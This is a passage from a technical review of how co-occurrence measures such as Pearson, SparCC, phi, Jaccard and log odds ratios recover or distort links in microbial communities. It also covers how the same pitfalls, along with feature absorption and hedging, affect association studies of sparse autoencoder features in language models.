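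Friedman and Alm tested Pearson correlation and SparCC, their method for recovering correlations from shares, on simulated communities of 50 species. They drew the absolute amounts from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. Each pair of species had a set probability of being perfectly correlated, with positive and negative links equally likely. All species had the same average abundance except one, which they made more or less dominant to vary the diversity. They simulated 50 communities per setting and took 500 samples from each.

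Pearson correlation had an error of about 0.02 in diverse communities with few links. The error rose to about 0.5 in communities as uneven as the vaginal samples, where a single *Lactobacillus* had a median share of 97%. Spearman correlation was only slightly better. SparCC's error never exceeded about 0.02.

Both of Pearson's figures follow from the shares adding up to a fixed total. With 50 equally common species, the average correlation between unrelated shares is −1/49, or −0.02. If one species makes up 97% of the community, every other species' share is close to its amount divided by the dominant species' amount. Two unrelated species then have a correlation of almost 0.5 because their shares have nearly the same divisor. If the dominant species made up only half of the community, the correlation would be about 0.2.

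Friedman and Alm describe SparCC as robust even when 30% of pairs are strongly correlated. But their planted links were as often negative as positive, so the average correlation stayed near zero, as SparCC requires. The simulations therefore don't test the case where SparCC should fail, in which most species rise and fall together.

Friedman and Alm also warn against judging a network by how few links appear in shuffled data. Species with strong positive correlations behave like a single species, which lowers the effective diversity and worsens the distortion from the fixed total. Shuffling breaks these correlations and removes part of the distortion, so the shuffled network can have few false links even if the original has many.

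In 2016, Weiss and a different group of colleagues compared eight correlation techniques on simulated data with rare species, many zeros and fixed totals. Sensitivity and precision varied widely between techniques. *Species abundance correlations carry limited information about microbial network interactions* (Pinto, Benincà and colleagues, 2022) cites the comparison as evidence that different tools produce very different networks from the same data.

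### The effect of zeros

Cougoul and colleagues isolated the effect of rarity by simulating two species in 50 samples. For every combination of prevalences from 5% to 95%, in steps of 5 percentage points, they simulated a perfect negative relation, no relation and a perfect positive relation. They started with two variables that follow a bell curve and converted them into counts with the required share of zeros by turning the lowest values into zeros, much as a threshold does in a sparse autoencoder.

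The comparison covered Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, mutual information, Bray-Curtis dissimilarity and the maximal information coefficient. Bray-Curtis dissimilarity is the total difference between two species' counts divided by the total of both counts. The maximal information coefficient is the highest normalized mutual information found when a scatterplot is divided into grids of different sizes.

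Mutual information and Bray-Curtis dissimilarity gave the same values for a perfect negative relation as for no relation, and Pearson correlation did little better. Spearman correlation and the maximal information coefficient detected negative relations, but less well at low prevalence. All five measures detected positive relations more easily, though these also became harder to detect when either species was rare.

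The lower limits on correlation explain why Spearman did better than Pearson. In these simulations, the standard deviation of a species' counts when present was about 1.4 times their mean. For two species that both have prevalence $p$, Pearson correlation then cannot fall below $-p/(3-p)$, while the limit for Spearman is $-p/(1-p)$ if $p$ is at most one half. With 50 samples, a negative correlation must be below about −0.28 to be significant at the 5% level. Spearman correlation can reach this value once both species occur in 22% of samples, but Pearson can reach it only if they occur in at least 65%. For features that fire on 0.1% of tokens with equally variable activations, detecting that two features never co-fire would take about nine times as many tokens with Pearson correlation as with Spearman.

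Cougoul and colleagues then tested three network tools, SparCC, SPIEC-EASI and CoNet, on simulated datasets of 100 species in 50 samples, with 50 positive and 50 negative links. All species in a dataset had the same prevalence, which ranged from 5% to 100% between datasets. All three tools did worse as zeros became more common, especially on negative links, and they reached their limits at a prevalence of about 20%. This is close to the 22% below which a negative Spearman correlation could not be significant. CoNet tests links by shuffling and resampling, and SPIEC-EASI uses log-ratios, but neither approach solved the problem.

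The same kind of conversion can be applied to features, most of which are far rarer than the rarest species in these tests. Suppose two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.5, and each fires only when it is in its top 0.1%. The phi coefficient of the firings is about 0.05. If the original correlation is −0.5, phi is −0.001. Phi is therefore about fifty times smaller in magnitude for the negative correlation, although the two correlations are equally strong.

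### Planted interactions

Ecologists usually want to know which species affect each other's growth, and a correlation is only indirect evidence of that. Several simulations therefore plant interactions instead of correlations. They use the generalized Lotka–Volterra model, in which the abundance $N_i$ of species $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt}=N_i\Big(r_i+\sum_j M_{ij}\,N_j\Big).$$

Here $r_i$ is species $i$'s own growth rate and $M_{ij}$ is the effect of species $j$ on the growth of species $i$. Each species also limits itself, usually with $M_{ii}=-1$. The researchers let the populations settle, record the abundances, repeat this for many sites and check whether a method can recover the nonzero entries of $M$.

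A case with two species shows why this is difficult. Let $\alpha$ be the effect of the second species on the first and $\beta$ the effect of the first on the second. If both survive, their abundances settle at $N_1=r_1+\alpha N_2$ and $N_2=r_2+\beta N_1$. If their growth rates vary independently between sites, with equal variance, solving these equations gives a correlation of

$$r=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2)(1+\beta^2)}}.$$

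| Relation | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both benefit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Both suffer | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.55 |
| Only one benefits | 0.3 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Predator and prey | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The two effects cancel for the predator and its prey, so no number of samples would reveal their interaction through correlation.

*Difficulty in inferring microbial community structure based on co-occurrence network approaches* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) reports a similar pattern in larger communities. The study tested nine methods on random networks, small-world networks, which consist mostly of tight clusters, and scale-free networks, in which a few species have very many links. The methods were relatively accurate when species competed and relatively inaccurate when one species fed on another. They also did worse when links were dense or very unevenly distributed. Pinto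 and colleagues, who used the same population model, likewise found that correlation-based methods were especially likely to miss relations in which two species affect each other differently, such as exploitation or one-sided benefit.

Coenen and Weitz studied viruses that infect microbes, another relation between exploiter and victim. They simulated 20 networks at each of three sizes, displaced the populations by 30% from equilibrium and took 100 samples over 200 hours. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all had an area under the curve of about 0.5, no better than guessing. In the smallest networks, the value sometimes differed from 0.5 by about 0.1, more often below it than above.

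Viruses often peak after their hosts, so Coenen and Weitz also allowed a delay of up to 100 hours. Except in a few small networks, the results were again close to chance. For each pair they used the delay with the strongest correlation, which also raises the scores of unrelated pairs. Choosing the token distance at which two features are most strongly associated would cause the same problem.

### Indirect links and mixed habitats

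In *Deciphering microbial interactions and detecting keystone species with co-occurrence networks*, Berry and Widder (2014) examined which unlinked pairs are falsely linked. Their standard simulation had about 100 species at each of 100 sites, with an average of two interactions per species. They counted a link if its association differed significantly from those in 1,000 shuffles of the data, after correcting for the false discovery rate.

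Most false links joined species two or three steps apart in the true network, such as two species that both interacted with a third. They were most common around hubs, the species with many interactions. In a feature dictionary, a general feature for program code could act as a hub. Specificity fell sharply as the share of interacting pairs rose. It was also low in communities of 10 to 20 species, where even two interactions per species link a large share of the pairs. Partial correlation is meant to remove indirect links, and in the simulations by Pinto and colleagues it controlled false links well when combined with a correction for multiple testing.

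Berry and Widder also simulated two habitats. Once more than 20% to 30% of species could live in only one habitat, specificity dropped rapidly, because species that shared a habitat appeared linked even if they never interacted. They recommend sampling from similar environments. Features can appear linked for the same reason in a corpus that mixes code with novels.

Berry and Widder also compared six association measures. Mutual information had the lowest specificity. Pearson and Spearman correlations had the highest sensitivity, while the Jaccard index, the only one of the six that uses just presence and absence, had very low sensitivity. They conclude that abundances contain important information that presence and absence lack. This is true of their simulation, in which any two sites shared 80% of their species, so presence varied little and most of the evidence was in the abundances. Rare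 features are the opposite case, because they vary mostly in whether they are active at all.

A network with many false links can still be useful for some purposes. Berry and Widder built a classifier that used four properties of a species' position in the co-occurrence network to identify keystone species, whose removal causes other species to die out. It was 85% accurate. They trained and tested it on sets with equal numbers of keystone and other species, so guessing would have been right half the time.

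### Do corrections for a fixed total help?

SparCC clearly beat Pearson correlation in Friedman and Alm's simulations, but the results with planted interactions are mixed. Berry and Widder found that converting absolute amounts to shares lowered specificity. SparCC restored it, but sensitivity was lower than with absolute amounts. SparCC failed on Coenen and Weitz's simulated viruses. Hirano and Takemoto found that four methods designed for compositional data (SparCC, REBACCA, CCLasso and SPIEC-EASI) did about as well as classical methods such as Pearson correlation, or worse.

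One reason for the difference is the definition of a true link. Friedman and Alm planted correlations between absolute amounts, and the fixed total was the main obstacle to recovering them. In the population models, a true link is an interaction, but even a perfect correction for the total recovers only the correlation between absolute amounts, which is zero for the predator and its prey in the table.

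Hirano and Takemoto's communities were also fairly even, so there was less distortion to correct. They drew growth rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and without interactions each species settles at an abundance equal to its growth rate. A hundred such species have an effective number of about 82, well above the 50 that Friedman and Alm consider sufficient for ordinary correlation. Interactions would change this number, but unless the interactions are strong, a single species is unlikely to make up 97% of such a community.

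How the methods are scored also matters. Berry and Widder counted links that passed a significance test, whereas Hirano and Takemoto measured how well each method ranked true links above false ones across all thresholds. A fixed total that lowers every correlation by a similar small amount can make many unrelated pairs significant in a large sample while barely changing how the pairs rank.

Weiss and colleagues also used a population model in 2016, but Hirano and Takemoto point out that it contained at most six species. This makes it a poor test of SparCC, which assumes many species.

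Large TopK dictionaries rarely need such a correction, because their fixed total distorts associations so little.

### How an autoencoder can reverse a link

Ecologists' simulations assume that the analyst knows which species they are counting. But features are learned, and training can change the association between two concepts before anyone measures it. Researchers study this with toy models. They assign a direction to each of a few concepts, choose how often each concept occurs and with which others, and add the directions of the concepts present to make an activation vector. They then train a sparse autoencoder on many such vectors and compare its features with the true concepts.

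In 2024, the interpretability researcher David Chanin and colleagues described absorption, a distortion in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one fires. In language models, for example, a feature for words that start with a certain letter may fail to fire on some of those words.

Suppose a general concept is present on 25% of tokens and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. An autoencoder with one feature per concept uses two active features on those 5% of tokens. It can use just one if the specific feature's direction also includes the general concept and the encoder switches the general feature off on these tokens. The encoder can do this by giving the general feature a negative weight on the specific concept's direction. The reconstruction is just as accurate, and the average number of active features per token falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so training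 that rewards sparsity favours absorption.

| In 1,000,000 tokens | True concepts | Learned features |
|---|---:|---:|
| General | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Specific | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Both | 50,000 | 0 |
| Both, expected by chance | 12,500 | 10,000 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Jaccard index | 0.20 | 0 |

The measured phi is the lowest that the features' rates allow, even though the true phi is the highest that the concepts' rates allow. A significance test would strongly support the negative link, because the two features never co-fire and 10,000 co-firings would be expected by chance. That link does exist between the features, but the concepts are positively linked.

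Absorption can also be partial. Let $p_G$ and $p_S$ be the rates of the general and the specific concept, and let $a$ be the share of the specific concept's tokens on which the general feature is silent. The covariance of the two features is then

$$p_S\big[(1-p_G)-a(1-p_S)\big].$$

In the example, it becomes negative once $a$ exceeds 79%. If the general concept is present on 1% of tokens and the specific one on 0.1%, the threshold is above 99%. For rare concepts, absorption is therefore more likely to weaken a positive link than to reverse it.

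Suppose B's concept is present on 10,500 tokens, including all 1,000 tokens with A's concept, but B's feature is silent on half of those 1,000. B then fires 10,000 times, 500 of them with A, as in the running example. The phi coefficient between the concepts would be 0.31, while the value measured between the features is 0.156. The same counts could also come from two concepts that overlap on only half of A's tokens, and no score computed from the four counts can distinguish the two cases.

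After complete absorption, the general and specific features never fire together, but the similarity of their directions can still reveal the link, because the specific feature's direction contains the general concept. If the two concepts are perpendicular and equally strong, the features' cosine similarity is 0.71. Counting how often the features fire in the same block of text may also help, because the general feature can still fire on other tokens in the block. The most direct check is to label the general concept in a sample of text and look at the tokens where its feature fails to fire.

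### When correlated concepts can be recovered

Correlated concepts cause problems even if neither contains the other. In 2025, Chanin and colleagues described feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few features blends correlated concepts into one direction. Suppose a feature fires at a constant strength whenever concept G is present, and the dictionary has no feature for concept S. Minimizing the squared error then adds S's direction to the feature's own, multiplied by

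$$\delta=P(S\mid G)-P(S\mid\text{not }G).$$

This is zero if the concepts are independent and negative if they occur together less often than they would by chance. For the general and specific concepts above, it is 0.2. Co-occurrence in the training text can itself make two features' directions similar, so similar directions are not independent confirmation that the features are associated.

Chanin and another colleague also reported in 2025 that autoencoders mix correlated concepts when they allow too few active features per token. In the extreme case, a TopK autoencoder keeps only one feature per token, so two features can never fire together. Suppose two concepts are each present on 10% of tokens and occur together on 5%, which gives a phi of 0.44. If the autoencoder keeps each concept's feature on half of the shared tokens, each feature fires on 7.5% of tokens and their phi is −0.08.

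A dictionary that is large enough and allows enough active features can still distort directions if training penalizes the sum of the activations. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of this penalty relative to the squared error. Suppose concept J occurs with concept H on a share $c$ of tokens and without it on a share $b$, and both have strength 1. If J's direction tilts towards H by a small angle $\theta$, H's feature can fire more weakly on the shared tokens, which saves about $\lambda c\,\theta$. On tokens with J alone, the tilt adds an error of about $b\,\theta^2$. The best tilt, in radians, is therefore

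$$\theta\approx\frac{\lambda c}{2b}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the tilt is about 3° if J occurs equally often with and without H, and roughly 14° if J occurs five times as often with H as without it. In both cases H's feature still fires on the shared tokens, but more weakly, so the on/off data remain correct while correlations that use magnitudes change. As J's occurrences without H become very rare, the tilt grows until H's feature stops firing on the shared tokens, which is absorption.

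An autoencoder can recover two correlated concepts only if it has enough features, enough active features per token and enough text in which each concept appears without the other. An analyst studying a real language model can choose the number of features and how many are active per token, but does not know how many are enough, because nobody has a complete list of the model's concepts.

Dividing one concept among several features can also create negative links. For example, the negative links between Bhalla and colleagues' features for different days of the week are evidence of how the dictionary divides the concept, and do not mean that texts about Monday rarely mention Tuesday.

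### Dependence on the simulated data

Methods do better in a simulation when their assumptions match how its data are generated. The calculations for toy autoencoders above also make simplifying assumptions, because they use a few perpendicular concepts of equal strength. A language model has many more concepts than dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap.

Planting links in real feature data would be a more realistic test. An analyst could first remove most of the existing links by shuffling the document order separately for each feature, then add co-firings to selected pairs and measure how many of those pairs each measure recovers, and at what precision. The analyst would still have to decide whether to spread the planted co-firings over many documents or concentrate them in a few, and this choice alone could change which measure does best. The test also could not detect absorption,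 because absorption alters the features before the analyst plants the links.

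## Microbiome networks checked against real data

Simulations cannot show how much these errors matter in natural communities, where nobody knows the true links. Ecologists have therefore looked for indirect evidence by shuffling real data to remove every link, applying different methods to the same samples and, occasionally, growing two species together in the laboratory.

### Shuffled data from the human body

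The Human Microbiome Project sampled bacteria from 18 sites on the human body. Friedman and Alm drew a network for each site, linking two species if their shares had a Pearson correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3. In the networks for the vagina, the crease behind the ear and the lining of the cheek, one species had negative links to many others. After they shuffled each species' counts to remove every real link, the Pearson networks for the least diverse sites were still much like those from the original data. SparCC found no correlations beyond ±0.3 in the shuffled data.

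Taking the links in the SparCC networks as the true ones, Friedman and Alm estimated that Pearson correlation on the original data missed 60% of the true links and produced three spurious links for every true one it found. Most of the errors came from the least diverse sites, as expected if the fixed total caused them. In the vaginal samples, for example, Pearson correlation missed a positive link that SparCC found between the dominant *Lactobacillus* and another species of the same genus.

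These estimates treat the SparCC network as correct, so they measure disagreement between two methods, not errors against verified links. A link that both methods report counts as true even if the two species merely share a habitat. Some of the disagreement may also have causes other than the fixed total. SparCC estimates correlations between logarithms, while the Pearson networks used untransformed shares. A pair also counts as an error if it falls just above the threshold by one method and just below it by the other. The shuffled networks are stronger evidence because every link in them is known to be false.

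A shuffled network can have few links even when many links in the real network are false, as Friedman and Alm found with the cheek samples. Suppose 50 equally common species form five groups of ten, and the species within each group rise and fall together. The groups are unrelated and equally variable, but their shares must add up to 1, so any two species from different groups have a correlation of −1/4. Shuffling leaves 50 independent species with an average correlation of only −1/49. With many samples and a threshold of ±0.2, the real network would contain 1,000 spurious negative links and the shuffled one would contain none.

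### Phi and Jaccard on skin bacteria

In 2017, Mainali and colleagues compared phi and Jaccard on 1,300 bacterial species in 286 skin samples, counting a species as present if more than 100 DNA sequences matched it. Of the species pairs that were significant by at least one measure, only 56.8% were significant by both. Fourteen percent of the pairs significant by phi were not significant by Jaccard, and 37.4% of those significant by Jaccard were not significant by phi.

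Rare species accounted for much of the disagreement between the measures. In 74% of all pairs, at least one species occurred in fewer than 10% of the samples. The measures agreed well when both species were moderately common. Jaccard gave more significant links when only one species was rare, and phi gave more when both were rare.

The null models must be the cause of this, as they are of the overall difference in significant links. Mainali and colleagues used the exact hypergeometric distribution for Jaccard and a different one for phi. They instead attribute the result to joint absences, which they distrust partly because sequencing may have missed a species or the samples may come from very different environments.

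Testing phi with a bell-curve approximation would produce both patterns. The table compares the exact test with the chi-squared approximation for two invented pairs in 286 samples. With a Bonferroni correction for 844,350 pairs, a p-value must be below $5.9\times10^{-8}$ to be significant.

| Samples with each species | Samples with both | Exact p-value | Chi-squared p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
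| 3 and 3 | 3 | $2.6\times10^{-7}$ | below $10^{-60}$ |
| 25 and 143 | 25 | $9\times10^{-9}$ | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ |

The pair of rare species passes only the approximate test, while the pair with one rare and one common species passes only the exact test. The skin data are therefore weak evidence for preferring Jaccard to phi, but they show how much the choice of test matters when species are rare.

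### Conclusions that changed with the index

Mainali and colleagues returned to the problem in 2022 and reanalysed three published datasets, replacing the Jaccard index with affinity, their version of the log odds ratio. They reported that the biological conclusions changed for all three datasets.

The most detailed case concerns plants on 16 islands of the Tuscan Archipelago in Italy. Chiarucci and colleagues had used 10,892 records of 1,831 species to compare the plants recorded on each island between 1830 and 1950 with those recorded between 1951 and 2015. The theory of island biogeography predicts that plant communities change less on larger islands and on better-connected ones. According to Mainali and colleagues, replacing Jaccard with affinity reversed the trends with number of species, island area and isolation, so that the results confirmed the theory instead of contradicting it.

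Two invented islands show how this can happen. Both draw their plants from the same pool of 1,831 species.

| | Small island | Large island |
|---|---:|---:|
| Species in each period | 100 | 1,000 |
| Species present in both periods | 80 | 850 |
| Expected by chance | 5 | 546 |
| Species absent in both periods | 1,711 | 681 |
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Log odds ratio | 5.8 | 3.2 |

The large island's two lists have the higher Jaccard similarity, but the small island's two lists have the higher log odds ratio because they overlap far more than expected by chance.

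It is less clear which result supports the theory. Both indices measure similarity, so a higher value means less has changed. Mainali and colleagues attribute the original result to Jaccard being too high on islands with many species, but that bias would make those islands look more stable, as the theory predicts. In the invented example, the large island lost 15% of its species and the small one 20%, yet the small island has the higher log odds ratio, largely because most of the pool was absent from it in both periods. The reanalysis is good evidence that changing the index can reverse a trend, but it does not establish that affinity gave the right answer.

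Mainali and colleagues also compared the islands with each other and found no relationship between Jaccard and affinity across pairs of islands. Pairs in which both islands had more than about 350 species tended to have a higher Jaccard index than other pairs, whereas affinity showed no pattern with the number of species.

In the second dataset, populations of *Escherichia coli* had evolved resistance to 12 antibiotics, and the researchers compared the antibiotics by the mutations they shared. The Jaccard index suggested that mutations that protect against one antibiotic rarely protect against another, but affinity was positive for many pairs, especially antibiotics that attack bacteria in similar ways. This match with what biologists know about the drugs is the best outside support for affinity in the three reanalyses.

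The antibiotic data are also the closest of the three to sparse features, because each mutation profile was small. Jaccard and affinity tended to rise together, but Jaccard values were low, and no fixed value meant no association. A and B are a similar case, with a Jaccard index of only 0.05.

The third dataset covered 34 diseases, compared by 20 biomarkers of oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells. Most pairs of diseases were slightly dissimilar by the Jaccard index, while affinity gave a mix of positive and negative links and grouped the diseases differently. With only 20 biomarkers, one more shared biomarker can change either index considerably. There was also no independent list of related diseases to check the groupings against.

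### The treatment of zeros

*Effective data filtering is prerequisite for robust microbial association network construction* (Wang and Tu, 2022) compares different treatments of zeros using the same data and correlation measure. The 139 ocean samples, from the Tara Oceans expedition, contained 35,650 types of microbe. Only 6.3% of these occurred in at least 60 samples, and nearly 90% of the values in each sample were zero.

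Wang and Tu compared six treatments:

1. Keep all zeros.
2. Replace zeros with values estimated from similar observations.
3. Replace every zero with 0.01.
4. Drop samples in which both microbes are absent, and replace the remaining zeros with 0.01.
5. Drop samples in which both are absent, and keep the remaining zeros.
6. Drop every sample in which either microbe is absent.

The treatment of zeros changed Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation coefficients about as much as the choice among these measures did. It affected microbes present in 30 to 60 samples more than those present in at least 60. Networks built with a correlation threshold of ±0.6 differed in structure, and even in their ten most connected microbes.

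Negative links were especially unstable, and many of the strong ones joined microbes that rarely occurred together. Wang and Tu recommend dropping joint absences and keeping the other zeros, but this creates negative correlations, as it did for A and B. If two unrelated species have prevalences $p_A$ and $p_B$, dropping their joint absences changes the phi coefficient from zero to

$$\phi=-\sqrt{(1-p_A)(1-p_B)}.$$

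For two species that each occur in 40 of 139 samples, this is −0.71, beyond the threshold for a strong negative link. Abundances would change the exact value but not remove the bias.

Wang and Tu also used their recommended treatment as the standard for judging the other five. Replacing zeros with 0.01 gave much higher correlations than this standard. They regard the difference as a bias, but the standard itself may be too low. They tried and failed to simulate data with known links and a realistic number of zeros. Their comparison therefore shows how sensitive the results are to the treatment of zeros, but not which treatment is most accurate.

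In the ocean data, SparCC's coefficients agreed closely with those of the other measures ($R^2$ above 0.95). Wang and Tu conclude that zeros probably affect SparCC as well. These results differ from Friedman and Alm's, possibly because the ocean samples were more diverse.

### Can a network reveal interactions?

In a 2019 perspective article in *The ISME Journal*, Carr and colleagues argued that correlation is almost never reliable evidence of direct interactions between microbes in nature. Carr's post about the article, *Inferring microbial interactions from relative abundance*, lists the main obstacles: species respond to each other nonlinearly, sequencing measures only each species' share of the sample, environments vary, important causes go unmeasured, and batches of samples differ for technical reasons.

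Carr had worked on an experiment that avoided most of these obstacles by growing twelve species of human gut bacteria under constant conditions, without differences between locations, and measuring absolute abundances repeatedly over time. The researchers could predict the community's development fairly accurately, but a few species affected the whole community in ways that could not be seen in pairs of species. If some interactions remain hidden under these conditions, a survey of gut or soil samples is unlikely to find them all.

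The argument for these networks is that they narrow down what to test. Carr accepts this use if researchers treat the links as hypotheses and confirm them by experiment. Even an inaccurate network can save many experiments. If 2% of all pairs interact, a laboratory that tests pairs at random needs about 50 experiments to find one interaction. Testing the links from a network with 25% precision reduces this to about four. The network does not help if most links come from shared habitats and interacting pairs are no more common among linked pairs than among others.

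Simulations offer limited support for this defence. In *Species abundance correlations carry limited information about microbial network interactions*, Pinto and colleagues simulated 300 hosts and varied the strength of species interactions from host to host. Partial correlations indicated the interacting species only when measurement noise was small compared with this variation. The sign of a correlation usually matched the sign of the stronger of the two effects between a pair of species. They concluded that correlations can hint at interactions but need independent validation.

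Das, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *In vitro co-cultures of human gut bacterial species*, built networks from 782 human gut samples using Spearman correlation and SparCC, which gave similar results. Species of *Bacteroides* and *Bifidobacterium* were generally negatively correlated with each other, while *Faecalibacterium* and *Roseburia* were positively correlated. To validate the networks, they chose one pair of species from each combination and grew the two species separately and together, with three repetitions.

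Acid may explain the negative link. *Bifidobacterium adolescentis* grew equally well alone and with *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron*, but *B. thetaiotaomicron* stopped growing after about 4 hours when the two were grown together, compared with 8 hours alone. The shared culture was much more acidic, with a pH of 4.0 after 8 hours, compared with 5.8 when *B. thetaiotaomicron* grew alone. In a separate experiment, adding acid also limited the growth of *B. thetaiotaomicron*. Das and colleagues concluded that acids from *B. adolescentis* probably inhibited it.

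The positive link received much weaker support. *Faecalibacterium prausnitzii* and *Roseburia inulinivorans* grew about equally well alone and together, whether or not the medium contained acetate, which both can use. Das and colleagues regard this as consistent with the positive correlation because neither species inhibited the other. But two species that do not interact would have given the same result, so shared gut conditions may explain the correlation just as well.

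The experiment tested only pairs that the network linked, so it cannot show whether linked pairs interact more often than unlinked pairs. The growth medium also mattered. Earlier experiments with single carbon sources had generally found more *Bacteroides* than *Bifidobacterium* in mixed cultures, whereas Das and colleagues, who supplied a mixture of starch and sugars, found more *Bifidobacterium* over time. A laboratory test can show that one species is able to inhibit another, but not that this inhibition caused the correlation in human guts.

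### Agreement between methods

*CMiNet* (2024) combines several methods into a consensus network to reduce the influence of any single algorithm. It offers nine established methods, including Pearson correlation, SparCC and two versions of SPIEC-EASI, and a new one based on conditional mutual information.

*OneNet* (Champion, Momal and colleagues, 2024) combines seven methods that estimate direct links. It runs each method on many random subsets of the samples and records how often the method selects each link. The methods differ greatly in how many links they report at the same level of stability, so OneNet adjusts their penalties until they report roughly equal numbers. It then averages the selection frequencies across methods and keeps the links with high averages.

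In simulations based on gut bacteria from patients with liver cirrhosis, OneNet produced slightly fewer links than the individual methods and had much higher precision. When the individual methods reported equal numbers of links, they had almost the same precision and recall as each other with up to 100 samples. Some disagreement between published networks may therefore come from how strict each method's default settings are.

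The test favoured these methods because all seven are based on models of direct links between Gaussian variables, and Champion and colleagues simulated the data by transforming Gaussian variables with known direct links. They also kept only the 159 of 1,990 species that were present in more than half of the samples. A consensus removes errors that differ between methods but keeps those they share. If every method lacks data on diet, a link that diet creates between two gut bacteria can appear in all of their results and remain in the consensus.

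*From 16S rDNA-seq count data to microbial interactions* (Mariotto, Baldan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on 9,450 simulated datasets. Species in the simulator interact only by competing for resources or feeding on what others release, so it does not assume fixed pairwise effects as Lotka–Volterra models do. The methods gave valid results only under restricted and often unrealistic conditions, and performance declined as the simulations became more realistic. Combining such methods is unlikely to help much if they all fail under the same conditions.

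Mariotto and colleagues relied on simulations because they saw no large-scale biological data with known interactions. *Understanding When Poisson Log-Normal Models Outperform Penalized Poisson Regression* (2026) assembles five smaller datasets in which laboratory experiments provide evidence for the links. Some come from communities of known gut bacteria in which researchers left out individual species or grew them in pairs. The datasets have 109 to 1,449 samples, 5 to 96 species and 21% to 66% zeros. They allow a direct test of accuracy instead of agreement, but they have at most 4,560 possible pairs of species, and none is nearly as sparse as feature activations counted by token.

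### Which failures carry over to features

The distortion in Friedman and Alm's Pearson networks depends on a few species making up most of each sample. It therefore matters for routers with few experts, especially if one expert receives most of the weight, but it matters little for large sparse dictionaries.

Dropping joint absences (cases where neither is present) causes larger errors for features than for species, because the spurious negative correlation it creates approaches −1 as features become rarer. The choice of significance test matters as much for rare features as for rare species. Mainali and colleagues objected to joint absences in 2017, but for features their objection applies mainly to counts by document.

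Other failures come from the small number of samples or from sequencing. With 286 skin samples, two species that occur only in the same three samples cannot pass the corrected threshold, and collecting more samples is expensive. An interpretability researcher can usually process more text, although the additional tokens help only if they come from new documents. A second round of sequencing may detect a species that the first one missed, whereas running the same text through the same model and autoencoder reproduces the same activations apart from small rounding differences. Laboratory batch effects and misidentified DNA also have no direct equivalent in autoencoder features. A feature can still fail to activate where its concept is present, but this error is systematic, so repeating the measurement will not reveal it.

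In both fields, the spurious links that are hardest to remove come from shared habitats. Bacteria from the same environment appear together whether or not they interact, as do features from the same kind of document, and neither collecting a larger sample nor taking a consensus of several methods corrects this. Experiments can distinguish some of these links from real interactions, and they are much easier to run on a language model. Das and colleagues had to grow bacteria without oxygen for up to 56 hours to test two pairs. In a language model, a researcher can switch off a feature in one layer and record the effect on thousands of features in the next.

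## Feature association measured in language models

There is no verified list of linked features for language models, so each study needs a substitute. Studies so far have used the directions of the features, planted texts, the judgement of another language model, repeatability, and changes in a model's output.

### Geometry as a yardstick

Li and colleagues compared their five scores on a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, of which an average of 41 are active per token. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, used up to 1,024 tokens of each, and counted co-firing in blocks of 256 tokens, for at most 200,000 blocks. For each score, they used spectral clustering, which divides a network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

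To judge the scores, they tested whether features that fire together also point in similar directions in the model's activation space. In one test, they grouped the features by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how far this grouping agreed, beyond chance, with the grouping by co-firing. In the other, they trained a classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-firing group from its direction, and tested it on the rest. Phi gave the best match in both tests.

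Li and colleagues also ran two null tests for phi, one shuffling the labels of the geometric groups and the other replacing the features' directions with random ones. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations away from these nulls, so co-firing and geometry are certainly related. These figures are a poor measure of how closely they are related, because they grow with the number of features. If co-firing and geometry each divide 16,384 features into two equal groups, the two groupings need to agree on only about 64% of features to be 954 standard deviations above chance, compared with 50% agreement by chance.

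Phi's lead may come from a simpler property than accuracy. The table compares two invented pairs of features. In the first pair, the features are unrelated, and each is active in half of all blocks. In the second, the features are strongly linked. Each is active in 1% of blocks, and in half of those blocks the other is active too.

| Score | Unrelated common pair | Linked rare pair |
|---|---:|---:|
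| Simple matching | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Phi | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Jaccard, Dice and overlap each give the two pairs the same score, so clustering by them partly groups features by how often they are active. Simple matching gives a high score to any two rare features, whether or not they are linked. Of the five scores, only phi is zero for every unrelated pair. The comparison therefore included only one score that corrects for chance and left out others, such as NPMI and the log odds ratio.

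Geometry is also the wrong standard for judging some real associations. The link between mathematical prompts and "hope" in Tulu-3's training data is real, but there is no reason for those two features to point in similar directions. In absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption*, a general and a specific feature can point in similar directions but never fire together. An accurate score would show a negative association between them, which would lower its agreement with geometry.

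Two findings in the appendices of Li and colleagues' paper add to these doubts. Features with similar directions had higher phi coefficients than random pairs, but the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12. If agreement with geometry measured accuracy, the phi coefficient would be less accurate in layer 0 than in layer 12, even though the formula is the same. In another layer-12 dictionary, a feature's direction varied with how often it fired, so a score that only grouped features by firing rate could match the geometry to some extent.

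Researchers disagree about how much feature directions reveal about which features are related. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups features by direction alone, on the grounds that features writing into the same part of the activation space may jointly encode one variable. Bhalla and colleagues, who studied graded and cyclical concepts, argue that features that share such a concept can be nearly perpendicular, or can cover neighbouring parts of it without pointing in similar directions.

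The groups are very unlikely to be due to chance, since each contains thousands of features. A fixed total can't create spurious links here because Gemma Scope autoencoders don't have one, and using blocks of equal size removes the effect of document length. Shared causes remain, and the groups largely reflect them. When the features were divided into three groups instead of two, one group was most active on code and mathematics, one on chat and parliamentary debates, and one on scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five scores, so the choice of score hardly matters for a map this coarse. Neither the map nor its match with geometry is enough to support a claim about two particular features.

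### Five scores on nine features

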